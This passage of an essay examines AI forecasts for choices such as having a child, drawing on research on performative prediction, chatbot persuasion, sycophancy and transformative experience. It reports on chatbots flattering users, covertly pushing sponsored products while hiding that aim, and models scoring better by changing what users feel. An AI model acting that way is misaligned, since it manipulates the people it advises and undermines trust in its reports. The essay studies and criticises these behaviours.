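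JobMate, a career system described in *Same Stories, Different Journeys* (2026), avoids part of the problem by not simulating the user. Each of its characters represents a real person who has written publicly about their career, and the original post stays on the screen beside the conversation. A user can question the character as they would a future self, then check its answers against the post. Villiger's doubt about simulated parents, that a real parent might serve just as well, suggests an experiment that none of these studies ran, in which one group would talk to their simulated future selves and another to people who have lived with the choice.

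## When a forecast changes the choice or the experience

A chatbot might tell a woman that she would rate her life as a mother 8 out of 10. She may have a child partly because of this forecast, which could lead her into a life that suits her badly. The forecast may also make her enjoy motherhood more, or less, than she otherwise would have. And when a researcher asks her five years later how satisfied she is, she may answer 8 partly because she remembers the forecast. If the forecast changes only how she describes her life, it does her no harm, but it misleads anyone who later relies on what she says.

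Researchers could separate these effects by recruiting pregnant women who have already decided to have the child, since a forecast would come too late to affect that decision. They would tell one group the forecast before the birth, tell another group only minutes before asking them to rate their lives, and never tell the rest. If the women who heard it at the last minute gave higher ratings than those who never heard it, the forecast would have changed how they described their lives. If the women who heard it before the birth gave even higher ratings, it would probably have changed their experience too.

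### Errors that a forecast can hide

A hypothetical model shows how a forecast that affects people can look more accurate than it was. Let *q* be the satisfaction someone would have felt without hearing a forecast, *f* the forecast, and *b* the weight the forecast has in what they go on to feel:

felt satisfaction = (1 − *b*) × *q* + *b* × *f*

Suppose the woman would have felt 5 if nobody had told her anything, the forecast is 8 and *b* is 0.5. She then feels 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5. Anyone who compares the forecast with the outcome sees an error of 1.5 points, but the forecast was 3 points above what she would otherwise have felt. If *b* is negative, a high forecast leads to disappointment, and the forecast looks worse than it was:

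| *b* | What she feels | Visible error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose that her life without a child would be a 6. Without the forecast, staying childless would be better for her. If she hears the forecast and has the child, and *b* is 0.5, her life is a 6.5. The forecast was badly wrong, but it improved her life with a child enough to make that the better option. If *b* is only 0.2, her life is a 5.6, and she would have been better off childless. If the forecast changes only how she describes her life, she feels 5 but says 6.5. Every survey would then count her choice as a success, although she is a point worse off than if she had stayed childless.

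### Gaining accuracy by changing people

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction "performative" when it affects the outcome it predicts, following a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. In *Predicting and Preferring*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin gives the example of a hedge fund whose model predicts that a stock will fall. The fund publicly bets against the stock, other investors lose confidence, and the price drops.

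Sharadin points out that you can remove an error from a prediction by changing the prediction to match the world or by changing the world to match the prediction. A weather model cannot make it rain, but hearing a prediction of your preferences can change them. Training that rewards only accuracy gives equal credit for either kind of change.

Sharadin writes about systems that predict patients' treatment preferences. In his invented dialogue, a hospital's model called Happy Patient has predicted that a patient prefers radiation to surgery. When the patient asks for surgery, the doctor offers gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps to protect the model's accuracy score. A doctor clearly should not do this, and Sharadin argues that using the prediction itself to change the patient's mind, for the sake of the same score, would be no better.

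Villiger thinks this already happens with systems that recommend songs and films. People tend to come to like what they see or hear repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. He imagines a viewer who pauses a recommended film several times because she is only moderately enjoying it. The streaming service could revise its estimate of her taste, or it could keep suggesting similar films until she liked them. Either would make its later predictions more accurate.

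The same two routes exist in the model above. With a forecast of 8 and a *b* of 0.5, the visible error is 1.5 points. A developer could halve it by lowering the forecast to 6.5, and the woman would then feel 5.75. Raising *b* to 0.75 would also halve it, because she would feel 7.25 after hearing 8. A more confident tone, more frequent reminders or a simulated future self that speaks in her voice might all raise *b*. A company that tested several versions of its product and kept the one with the smallest error could unintentionally choose the most influential version.

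A model can improve its score by influencing people if developers retrain it, or choose between versions of it, using the outcomes of people who saw its forecasts. This incentive is absent when the model learns only from records of people who never saw them.

Retraining can also correct a bad forecast, though slowly. Suppose that every five years a developer replaces the forecast with the average satisfaction of the parents who heard the last one, and that without a forecast all of them would have rated their satisfaction 5. With a *b* of 0.5, the forecast falls from 8 to 6.5, then 5.75, then about 5.4. It takes 15 years to come within half a point of 5, and everyone who chose in the meantime relied on a number that was too high.

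### Dummy pills and higher standards

Medicine has the best-known evidence that expectations can change how people feel. In a placebo effect, patients feel better after a dummy treatment because they expect it to help. In a nocebo effect, people feel worse because they expect harm. In the SAMSON trial, published in 2020, British researchers gave 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects four monthly bottles of a statin, four of dummy tablets and four empty ones, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 100, symptoms averaged 16.3 in the statin months, 15.4 in the dummy months and 8.0 in the months without tablets. Most of the extra symptoms in the statin months therefore came from taking a tablet rather than from the statin.

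This corresponds to a positive *b*, since people who expected to feel worse did feel worse. But the participants rated their own symptoms, so the trial can't show how much of the difference was in how they felt and how much was in how they rated it. The trial also concerned aches and tiredness over single months. The effect of expectations on parenthood may not be as large, because parents get plenty of direct evidence from life with their child.

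A negative *b* is also possible. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal problem with either an agreeable chatbot or a neutral one. Those who had used the agreeable one expected that it would take slightly more effort to be understood by someone close to them.

In a longer experiment with 1,364 people, the chatbot groups had such conversations every other day for three weeks. Users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises people's standards for human company. The difference is small, and the chatbot made no forecasts, but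 a very positive forecast of family life could similarly raise a parent's standards.

Whether *b* is positive or negative for parenthood may depend on what the forecast leads people to expect. Someone who has heard that the first months are often miserable may take a terrible week as normal, while someone who has heard only about joy may take it as a sign that something is wrong with them. A forecast of 8 that also describes the bad weeks might therefore affect people differently from the number alone.

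### Acting on what a chatbot recommends

A chatbot's forecast can influence a choice only if people act on it, and many say they do act on what chatbots tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the control group about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

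People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. Over 60% reported following advice even when automated graders rated it highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Yet people who received the advice felt slightly worse than the controls straight after the conversation, and no different at the follow-up.

These figures probably overstate the chatbot's influence, because participants reported their own behaviour and may have wanted to please the researchers. Someone who updated her CV on the chatbot's advice might also have updated it anyway. The trial does show that people are willing to take a chatbot's advice on serious matters after a single conversation, but not that they would have a child on its recommendation.

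In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told 19 language models to persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues, whereas Luettgau and colleagues did not tell their chatbot to push people towards a particular decision. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people's agreement with a political statement by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models given only a general instruction to be persuasive. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

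Chatbots are now more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. In a related test, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

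Changing what people think and getting them to act seem to be partly separate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the conversations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Similarly, a conversation might lead someone who already leans towards parenthood to have a child without changing how valuable they expect parenthood to be. The comparison is limited because signing a petition takes a few minutes and has few consequences for the signer.

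All these participants were in paid studies that gave them a subject to discuss, and a chatbot has fewer opportunities to persuade in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 American voters used a general-purpose chatbot for eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved its users' opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, partly because 40% of them never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. A single open conversation on the subject moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

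That is reassuring about politics, but less so for a would-be parent, who raises the subject herself. In a smaller experiment closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced view or was instructed to present social media positively. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

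### Advice that agrees with the user

A chatbot can also influence someone without promoting a particular conclusion. Language models often agree with users or flatter them more than is warranted, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given online posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

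The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable chatbot or a less agreeable one. Those who used the agreeable version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make other amends. They also trusted it more and thought its answers were better. In an earlier version of the study with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that agreeable answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This could be especially harmful when a couple disagree about having a child, since each could come away from a chatbot more certain and less interested in the other's reasons.

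A forecast is also less informative when it agrees with the user's mood. If a hopeful woman gets an 8 and an anxious woman gets a 4 because of how they sounded, they have learned only how they sounded. But each may now count her mood and the forecast as two independent pieces of evidence.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from a week in December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations and checked a sample of the ratings against human judgements. They found severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

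Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with them. The second most common risk was false precision, which meant giving specific answers to questions nobody can answer, often about the future. "You would be an 8" is an example if the evidence supports only a wide range. In separate data on user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received higher approval than average, so users' ratings are a poor guide to whether a forecast is sound.

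### When influence is objectionable

Friends and books also shape what people expect of parenthood, and someone who shut out all such influences would make worse choices. Sharadin notes that outside influence on someone's preferences is not wrong in itself. A person who moves to Mexico City may come to like coriander, and there is nothing wrong with that, but there would be if someone beat her every day until she liked it.

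Sharma and colleagues propose that a conversation with AI disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. On this view, neither changing someone's behaviour nor letting them defer to an adviser is harmful in itself. For example, a forecast that corrects a woman's exaggerated fear of motherhood may change her life without disempowering her.

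But a forecast that makes itself true could pass the part of the test that concerns beliefs. If *b* is 1 and a woman believes a forecast of 8, her belief will be true even if the chatbot had no evidence for the number. The problem seems to be that she mistook an influence on her for information about herself. Nobody asked whether she wanted that influence, though she might have welcomed it, just as some patients would welcome a placebo.

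A chatbot's mistakes can affect more people than a friend's because it talks to more people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at their rate of severe belief distortion, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 cases. A shared forecast could also make people more alike, whereas different friends would probably have given them different expectations. Suppose three people would have rated parenthood at 3, 5 and 7, and all of them hear a forecast of 5. If *b* is 0.5, each rating moves halfway to the forecast, so they end up at 4, 5 and 6. This halves the forecast's errors, making it look more accurate than it was, and makes their experiences of parenthood more similar.

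Hidden aims are harder to allow for than open ones. A daughter can allow for her mother's bias if she knows her mother longs for grandchildren. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With the search engine, which listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did, and only about one in five of those users noticed any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its purpose, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and even fewer noticed. An unwanted e-book costs little, and people may resist more when deciding whether to have a child. But a fertility company or a careers service could have a strong interest in what someone decides,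 and the user would have trouble telling if its chatbot was promoting that interest.

Personalisation has mattered less than many people feared. In the political experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, giving a model information about the person added only 0.43 points to its effect. In the UK trial of personal advice, personalisation raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions of the chatbot had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire or of their earlier conversations. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalisation did. None of these studies used a simulated future self with the user's face and voice, which might have a stronger effect.

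A conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model, even though being able to ask for evidence and raise objections ought to protect people who use a chatbot. One reason may be that a chatbot can answer objections so quickly. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. A friend also has the advantage of disagreeing without being asked, which an agreeable chatbot seldom does.

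### Possible safeguards

Users could write down their own forecast, with their reasons, before asking for the chatbot's. Afterwards they could check how far it had moved them and which new fact justified the change. None of these experiments compared people who did this with people who did not. Participants in the political experiments recorded their opinions beforehand and still changed them, and the people who switched options after talking to avatars of their future selves had also stated a preference first. The career trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed could have tested the idea by adding a group that wrote in the journal first and then used the chatbot.

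Warnings and labels have done little to reduce the influence of AI advice. In the e-book experiment, the share who chose a promoted book was 55.5% with a warning and a "Sponsored" label and 61.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that agreeable advice had much the same effect whether people believed it came from an AI or a person, and whether its tone was warm or machine-like. Telling people afterwards did not undo the influence. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and again offered a dollar in exchange for the chosen book, the share who kept it fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

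There is better evidence for making AI answers shorter and slower. Limiting AI to human speed and length reduced its effect on political opinions by 4.2 points. These limits also reduce how much accurate information users receive, so they would be more suitable when a chatbot states its forecast than when it searches through parents' accounts.

A developer could also make a chatbot less agreeable, but many users would not choose it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try agreeable, neutral and challenging versions, the agreeable one was the version that 54.6% most wanted to keep using, often because it seemed to understand them best. A would-be parent could still ask the chatbot for the best case against the option they favour, or have their partner ask the same question separately and compare the answers.

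Sharadin proposes making sure that doctors gain nothing from a model's accuracy when they discuss treatment with a patient. He finds no reliable way to prove that a model's training has not rewarded it for changing people, and he thinks ethics boards should block trials with patients until there is one. Blocking trials seems too strict for a model that has learned only from people who never saw its forecasts, but reasonable for one that developers keep adjusting to its users' outcomes.

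Developers could measure the influence directly by recruiting people who had already decided to have a child and, with their consent, showing a random half of them a forecast. Suppose everyone's forecast was 8, and average satisfaction, reported after the child was born, was 6.5 among those who saw the forecast and 5 among those who did not. The estimate of *b* would be (6.5 − 5) / (8 − 5) = 0.5, though it would include any effect on how people describe their lives. The developers should then compare the forecast with the average of 5 from the people who did not see it. If they scored and retrained the model only on people who had not seen its forecasts, it could no longer become more accurate by changing its users.

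## What an accurate forecast would leave undecided

Suppose developers solve all these problems, and a program gives a woman an accurate forecast of what her life as a mother would be worth to her and how her values would change. She might still not know whether to have a child. She would know that she would be glad as a mother, but not how much weight to give that gladness relative to what she wants now.

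### Every convert recommends it

In *Vampires and life decisions* (Oxford University Press, 2014), Paul illustrates this problem by imagining a one-time chance to become a vampire for ever. Vampires are strong, fast and immortal, and they look fantastic in everything they wear. They also sleep in coffins, avoid sunlight and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. All the chooser's friends, who used to have similar interests and views, have already become vampires. They all love it, and they say that they would never go back and that a mere human couldn't understand why.

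The Mystery Closet also had unanimous reviews, and Mary should go in, but nothing suggests that it changes what its customers care about. The vampires, by contrast, judge their new life by values they acquired with it. In the *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul asks whether anyone should make an irreversible choice on the word of vampires, who have a reputation for manipulating people and whose desires the bite may have twisted.

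Even if the vampires are sincere, their praise may carry little information. Suppose the chooser thinks life as a vampire is equally likely to be good or bad by her present standards. If the bite makes people love being vampires whatever the life is like, every convert will praise it either way, so after a hundred reports she should still think the odds are even. She would learn more by asking whether her friends still see their human families or finish the books they were writing.

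An accurate forecast would include those answers, but it would leave open Paul's question of whether the human's assessment or the vampire's should determine who the person becomes. The human has never lived as a vampire, and the vampire may no longer care about what the human would lose.

Paul (2014) raises the same question about parenthood in *The Transformative Experience*, a talk to a group of scientists. She describes someone who loves life without children and sees being child-free as part of who they are. All the research and all their friends indicate that, once they had a child, they would think parenthood far better. If the right choice is whatever the later self will value most, this person should have a child they do not want. In the discussion afterwards, David Rand suggested that natural selection gives people good reason to expect to be glad they had children. Paul replied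 that acting on that expectation would still amount to replacing the present self with a future one. She thought it deeply problematic to tell people who don't want children that they are irrational.

People sometimes fear that their later selves will approve of how they have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will inherit a fortune and fears that he will lose his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as having ceased to exist if that happens. A forecast that he would be a contented conservative at 50 would confirm his fear and give him no reason to look forward to that life.

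### Cut off from the person one would become

The young Russian's problem is metaphysical alienation from the man he would become. Unlike epistemic alienation, it does not depend on whose data a forecast uses. Even a forecast drawn entirely from his own life could describe a man whose priorities he does not share.

In the *Précis*, Paul says that, strictly speaking, someone remains the same person after a transformation, though the self has changed in some deep way. So "metaphysical" here does not mean that the experience destroys one person and creates another. The philosopher Chan, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, also thinks that the person survives, but she holds that self-interest depends on practical identity, which consists of things like a person's core preferences and goals. She applies this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should try to believe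 in God because eternal happiness outweighs any finite loss. Chan replies that the believer's happiness would not benefit the unbeliever, whose practical identity would not survive the conversion.

Perhaps this is right about some conversions, but it seems too strong for most parents. A woman who comes to care less about promotion may keep her friends, her politics and her sense of humour. People's sense of whether they would survive a change is also an uncertain guide. The encyclopedia cites research by Molouki and colleagues, who found that people regard negative or unwanted changes as more drastic. So someone who says "that wouldn't be me any more" may partly mean that they dislike the change.

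Villiger argues that even perfect predictions would leave transformative choices undetermined, because how to weigh present values against future ones is a normative question. Dementia can raise this question even when there is nothing left to predict. A woman may have written years ago that she would not want life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia, and may now seem to enjoy her days and want to go on living. Her doctors can know both preferences and still disagree about which to follow.

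Villiger is right that no prediction can determine how much weight to give a person's present values relative to her future ones. But a prediction can show whether the weighting matters. If a woman wants a child now and would later be glad she had one, her present and future values support the same choice. The weighting matters only when they conflict, and even then it may be possible to work out what weighting would change the decision.

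### Weighing two selves

Pettigrew offers a method for choosing when a person's values change over time in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats the person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, each with their own values, and takes a weighted average of how they value each option. The person then chooses the option with the highest average.

Suppose a woman's present self rates staying childless at 6 and having a child at 2. As a mother, she would rate staying childless at 3 and having the child at 9. Let *w* be the weight of her present self, and 1 − *w* the weight of her later self. Then:

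value of staying = 6*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 3*w*

value of changing = 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

The two are equal when *w* is 0.6. Below that she should have the child, and above it she should not:

| Weight of present self | Staying | Changing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 6.9 | Changing |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | Changing |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Equal |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 | Staying |

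A program could calculate that the threshold is 0.6 without showing which side of it she should be on. Knowing the threshold would help if she felt sure her present values deserved at least three-quarters of the weight, or no more than a quarter, but not much if she thought both selves should count about equally and had no exact figure in mind.

The threshold also depends on how certain the forecast is. Suppose motherhood has only an 80% chance of changing her ratings to 3 and 9, and a 20% chance of leaving them at 6 and 2. Her later self's expected ratings are then 3.6 for staying and 7.6 for changing, and the threshold falls to 0.5. If she had settled on a weight of 0.55, the lower threshold would reverse her decision.

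Another problem is that the later self who rates staying at 3 exists only if the woman has the child. If she stays childless, she may go on rating her life at 6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has over those they would have had in another life. If we apply that idea by counting only the selves who would exist under each option, staying is worth 6 whatever the weight, while changing is still worth 9 − 7*w*. The threshold for *w* drops to about 0.43. At equal weights she should now stay childless, although the forecasts are the same.

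Paul objects that the method treats future selves as other people, whereas a chooser needs to see the future self as her own. She also doubts that we can compare the numbers, which is the scale problem again. The mother's 9 may not mean the same as the childless woman's 9. If three of the mother's points equaled one of the childless woman's, the threshold in the original example would fall from 0.6 to about 0.33.

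Pettigrew has a method for matching the scales, but it doesn't determine how much weight each self should get. A 30-year-old who weighted each self by how long it would last would give most of the weight to the mother, who might live for another 50 years. If she weighted selves by how much they resembled her now, the mother would count for less the more motherhood changed her. A conversation with a simulated future self can also increase felt similarity. If such a conversation led her to give the mother more weight, it could change her decision without giving her any new information about motherhood.

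### Choosing in order to find out

Paul suggests that people ask whether they want to discover who they would become, instead of weighing which life would be better for them. On this view, a person can rationally have a child to find out what parenthood is like, or decline because they don't want to find out.

An accurate forecast would still leave something to discover. It could predict that a woman would love her child more than her work, but she would still not know what that love was like. If it also predicted a 30% chance of lasting misery, though, curiosity about the experience would seem a poor reason to have a child. Paul herself says that people can try durian just for the sake of discovery because little is at stake, and that high-stakes choices are harder.

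The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two more objections. First, someone who has a child purely for the sake of discovery fails to consider the child, who will have to live with a parent who may not like the result. Second, the proposal gives no guidance when both options are transformative, as when someone must choose between emigrating and becoming a parent. The philosopher Agnes Callard similarly objects that valuing discovery for its own sake gives no way to value one discovery above another.

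Callard thinks people often change by aspiring to values they only partly grasp. Someone learning to appreciate wine doesn't yet know what they will come to taste in it, but can have good reason to keep practising. Would-be parents may likewise spend years reading about children, looking after other people's and imagining their own, so the decision to have a child is one step in a longer change. On this view, a person's later self isn't wholly foreign to her, because she has been trying to become that self.

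Register and colleagues think foresight can make such a choice more authentic, because a person can ask in advance whether she endorses the change in her values. A woman might rate life as a mother at 2 because it would interrupt her career, yet think it would be good to come to care more about a child than a career. The young Russian also evaluates how he would change, and he rejects the change.

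This partly answers Villiger, because people have values about which changes they would welcome, and these can help them set the weights. But the test still relies on the present self's judgement. Someone raised to despise every way of life but their own might reject a change that would be good for them, and the forecast could not show that they were mistaken.

Register and colleagues also worry that users will treat a forecast as an instruction, or lose the sense that they can shape their own lives. The philosopher Akhlaghi argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when other people choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. A program consistent with such a duty could show a woman how motherhood would probably change her priorities and how much weight she would have to give those new priorities for her decision to change, while leaving her to choose the weight.

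### Informed consent to an unfamiliar life

A woman may accept all this and still make a choice she cannot undo. Whether her choice counts as informed matters most in medicine, where doctors need a patient's informed consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to something that someone else will do to them. In this strict sense, a fertility clinic needs a woman's informed consent before treating her, but nobody needs it for her to try for a baby at home.

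Disclosure, understanding and appreciation are different. Suppose a 28-year-old asks for sterilisation, and her surgeon discloses that she should regard the operation as permanent and that about a fifth of women who have it at 30 or younger later regret it. She understands this if she can explain it in her own words. She appreciates it if she also takes seriously that she could be among that fifth, and has some idea of what it would mean to want a child at 38 and be unable to conceive.

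AI could help considerably with disclosure, since it can explain the same risk in several ways and answer questions at any hour. A good system would also disclose how often its own forecasts had been wrong. It could check understanding by asking the woman to explain what a one-in-five chance means. Appreciation is harder, because the program could show her accounts by women who had been just as certain at 28, but it could not make her feel the wish for a child that she might have later.

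Some writers think this gap can prevent informed consent. The bioethicist Bjørn Hofmann, whom Villiger cites, argued in 2023 that disease itself can be transformative and can therefore undermine patients' ability to decide rationally and give informed consent. He thinks such cases are limited but important. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* distinguishes this problem from ordinary medical uncertainty, in which patients can at least roughly estimate what each possible outcome would be worth to them.

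BMJ's *Can unpredictability undermine consent?* (2025) discusses Joona Räsänen's argument that abortion too is a transformative experience, which can change a person's values, identity and outlook. Others reply that consent has never required full foresight. People consent to high-risk surgery without knowing how it will turn out, and a doctor cannot have a duty to disclose what nobody knows. If the doctor explains that some effects are unforeseeable, the patient can decide whether to accept that uncertainty. A stricter rule would prevent people from choosing transformative treatments for themselves, even though the requirement of consent is meant to protect their choices.

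*Chronic illness as transformative activity* argues that patients with chronic illnesses often adapt gradually and help shape who they become, guided by how they want to live. Doctors who present an illness this way may strengthen a patient's autonomy. New parents also shape some of the change in themselves, so a forecast that treated that change as something that merely happens to them would leave out part of the process.

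Defenders of consent have the better case about permission. A competent adult can authorise a surgeon to operate even if she knows that she cannot foresee how the operation will change her. But valid permission does not make a decision well informed, and Egerton (2023) argues that medicine needs better ways to support patients who face transformative choices.

Low regret would not prove that patients knew enough when they chose. If a treatment changes people so that they approve of it, few will regret it, however little they knew beforehand. Regret does not prove that consent was uninformed either, because a patient can understand and accept a one-in-five risk and then be unlucky.

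Irreversibility matters because it raises the cost of misplaced confidence. Suppose a program gives a woman an 80% chance that life in another country will be worth 20 to her and a 20% chance that it will be worth −20. Staying at home is worth 5. If she could never return, the expected value of moving would be:

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × (−20) = 12

If the true chance of the good outcome is only 60%, the expected value of moving is 4 and she should stay. Now suppose she can come home after an unhappy year, and that this would be worth 2 to her overall. The expected value of moving is then 16.4 if the program is right and 12.8 if it is overconfident. She should go in either case, so the program's overconfidence would lead her into a bad decision only if she could not return.

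### When patients read other patients' stories

Hospitals already have some experience of adding first-person accounts to information about serious choices. Patient decision aids are leaflets, websites or videos that set out treatment options, and some include stories from people who have been through treatment. *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* reviewed research published up to 2012, selecting 11 papers reporting 13 studies from 734 search results. In every study, people's judgements or decisions differed depending on whether the aid included a patient's story. When the two versions contained similar information, people learned equally well from both.

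So the stories changed what people thought or chose without teaching them more of the facts. They may have helped readers appreciate what a side effect would mean in daily life. They may also have led readers to give one person's experience too much weight. We cannot distinguish these explanations by measuring knowledge and choice, because a patient who chose differently after reading a story may have chosen better or worse.

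*The Implementation of Shared Decision-Making Using Patient Decision Aid Tools* summarises a 2014 trial by Shaffer and colleagues in which 200 women considered a hypothetical choice of surgery for early breast cancer. Half watched an hour-long video that included stories from 12 survivors, and the other half watched a version without the stories. The stories affected the women's motivations for their choices and how trustworthy and emotional they found the video.

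A dozen stories cannot represent rare outcomes in proportion. If a complication affects 2% of patients, a video with 12 survivors must either leave it out or give it one story in 12, which is about 8%. The problem is smaller for a program that quotes hundreds of accounts and larger for one that offers three simulated future selves.

*The Effect of Patient Narratives on Information Search* gives several reasons to expect stories to influence people more than statistics do. Readers can become absorbed in a story and think about it at greater length, and people tend to rely on individual cases over numbers. But the paper notes that studies disagree about how stories affect health decisions. *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template*, which describes an aid for people with a genetic risk of cancer, reports that international standards for decision aids leave out personal stories because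 there is no clear evidence that these stories improve decisions.

The aid's designers included stories anyway, because patients found them reassuring and engaging. They made the stories optional and had the narrators describe how they reached a decision, but not how it turned out. They still worried that readers would follow whichever narrator they felt closest to, and that pictures of the narrators might make this worse. Users would be most likely to follow a simulated future self with their own face and voice. For a would-be parent, stories about how people decided would avoid some of this risk, but they would leave out how the decisions turned out, which is what she most wants to hear about.

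### What a trial or a delay can add

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about big decisions before Paul did, suggested that people who cannot choose rationally can still choose reasonably. They can make the change less abrupt and keep a way back for as long as possible. For example, a couple can live together before they marry. The *Précis* notes that when an experience is easy to undo, people can try it and see.

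A trial gives someone memories of their own, which a forecast cannot. A woman who looks after her sister's toddler for a month has what Cath calls silver knowledge of parenthood. She also learns how she reacts, and she may learn more from that than from how similar people have reacted. Some people with body integrity identity disorder, who feel that a healthy limb is not part of their body, tie up a leg and use crutches. They learn how strangers respond and how tiring it is to get around, though not what it is like to know the leg is gone for good.

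This kind of evidence can improve even a perfectly calibrated forecast. Suppose a program gives the woman an 80% chance of being a delighted parent, and that three-quarters of future delighted parents would enjoy the month with the toddler, but only a quarter of future miserable ones would. If she enjoys it, her chance of being delighted rises to about 92%. If she doesn't, it falls to about 57%. If delight is worth 20, misery −20 and childless life 5, the expected value of having a child is about 17 after a good month and about 3 after a bad one, so a bad month could reverse a decision that the forecast supported.

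Trials have limits too, because nobody can become a parent or a vampire for a month. An aunt can hand the toddler back, and she may feel little of the attachment a parent would. Fostering comes closer to parenthood, but a foster child has needs of their own and shouldn't be used to help an adult decide whether to become a parent.

A trial can also change the values of the person trying it. A cult that invites newcomers to a free weekend is both offering a trial and recruiting them. If each visit makes the next one more attractive, a series of steps that each seem small may lead someone where they would once have refused to go. It may help to write down beforehand what would count as a reason to stop, and to give the note to a friend who isn't taking part. The young Russian did something similar when he asked his wife to remember his ideals.

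Delay is less demanding than a trial and shows whether a preference lasts. A woman could note on the first of each month whether she wants a child. If she wrote "yes" 11 times in a year, she would know that her wish had lasted, which no single conversation could show. If she wrote it six times, mostly after good weeks at work, she might put less trust in how she feels on the day she decides. Some of a chatbot's influence could also wear off over the year. But a woman of 41 may not have a year to spare, because her chance of conceiving falls while she waits.
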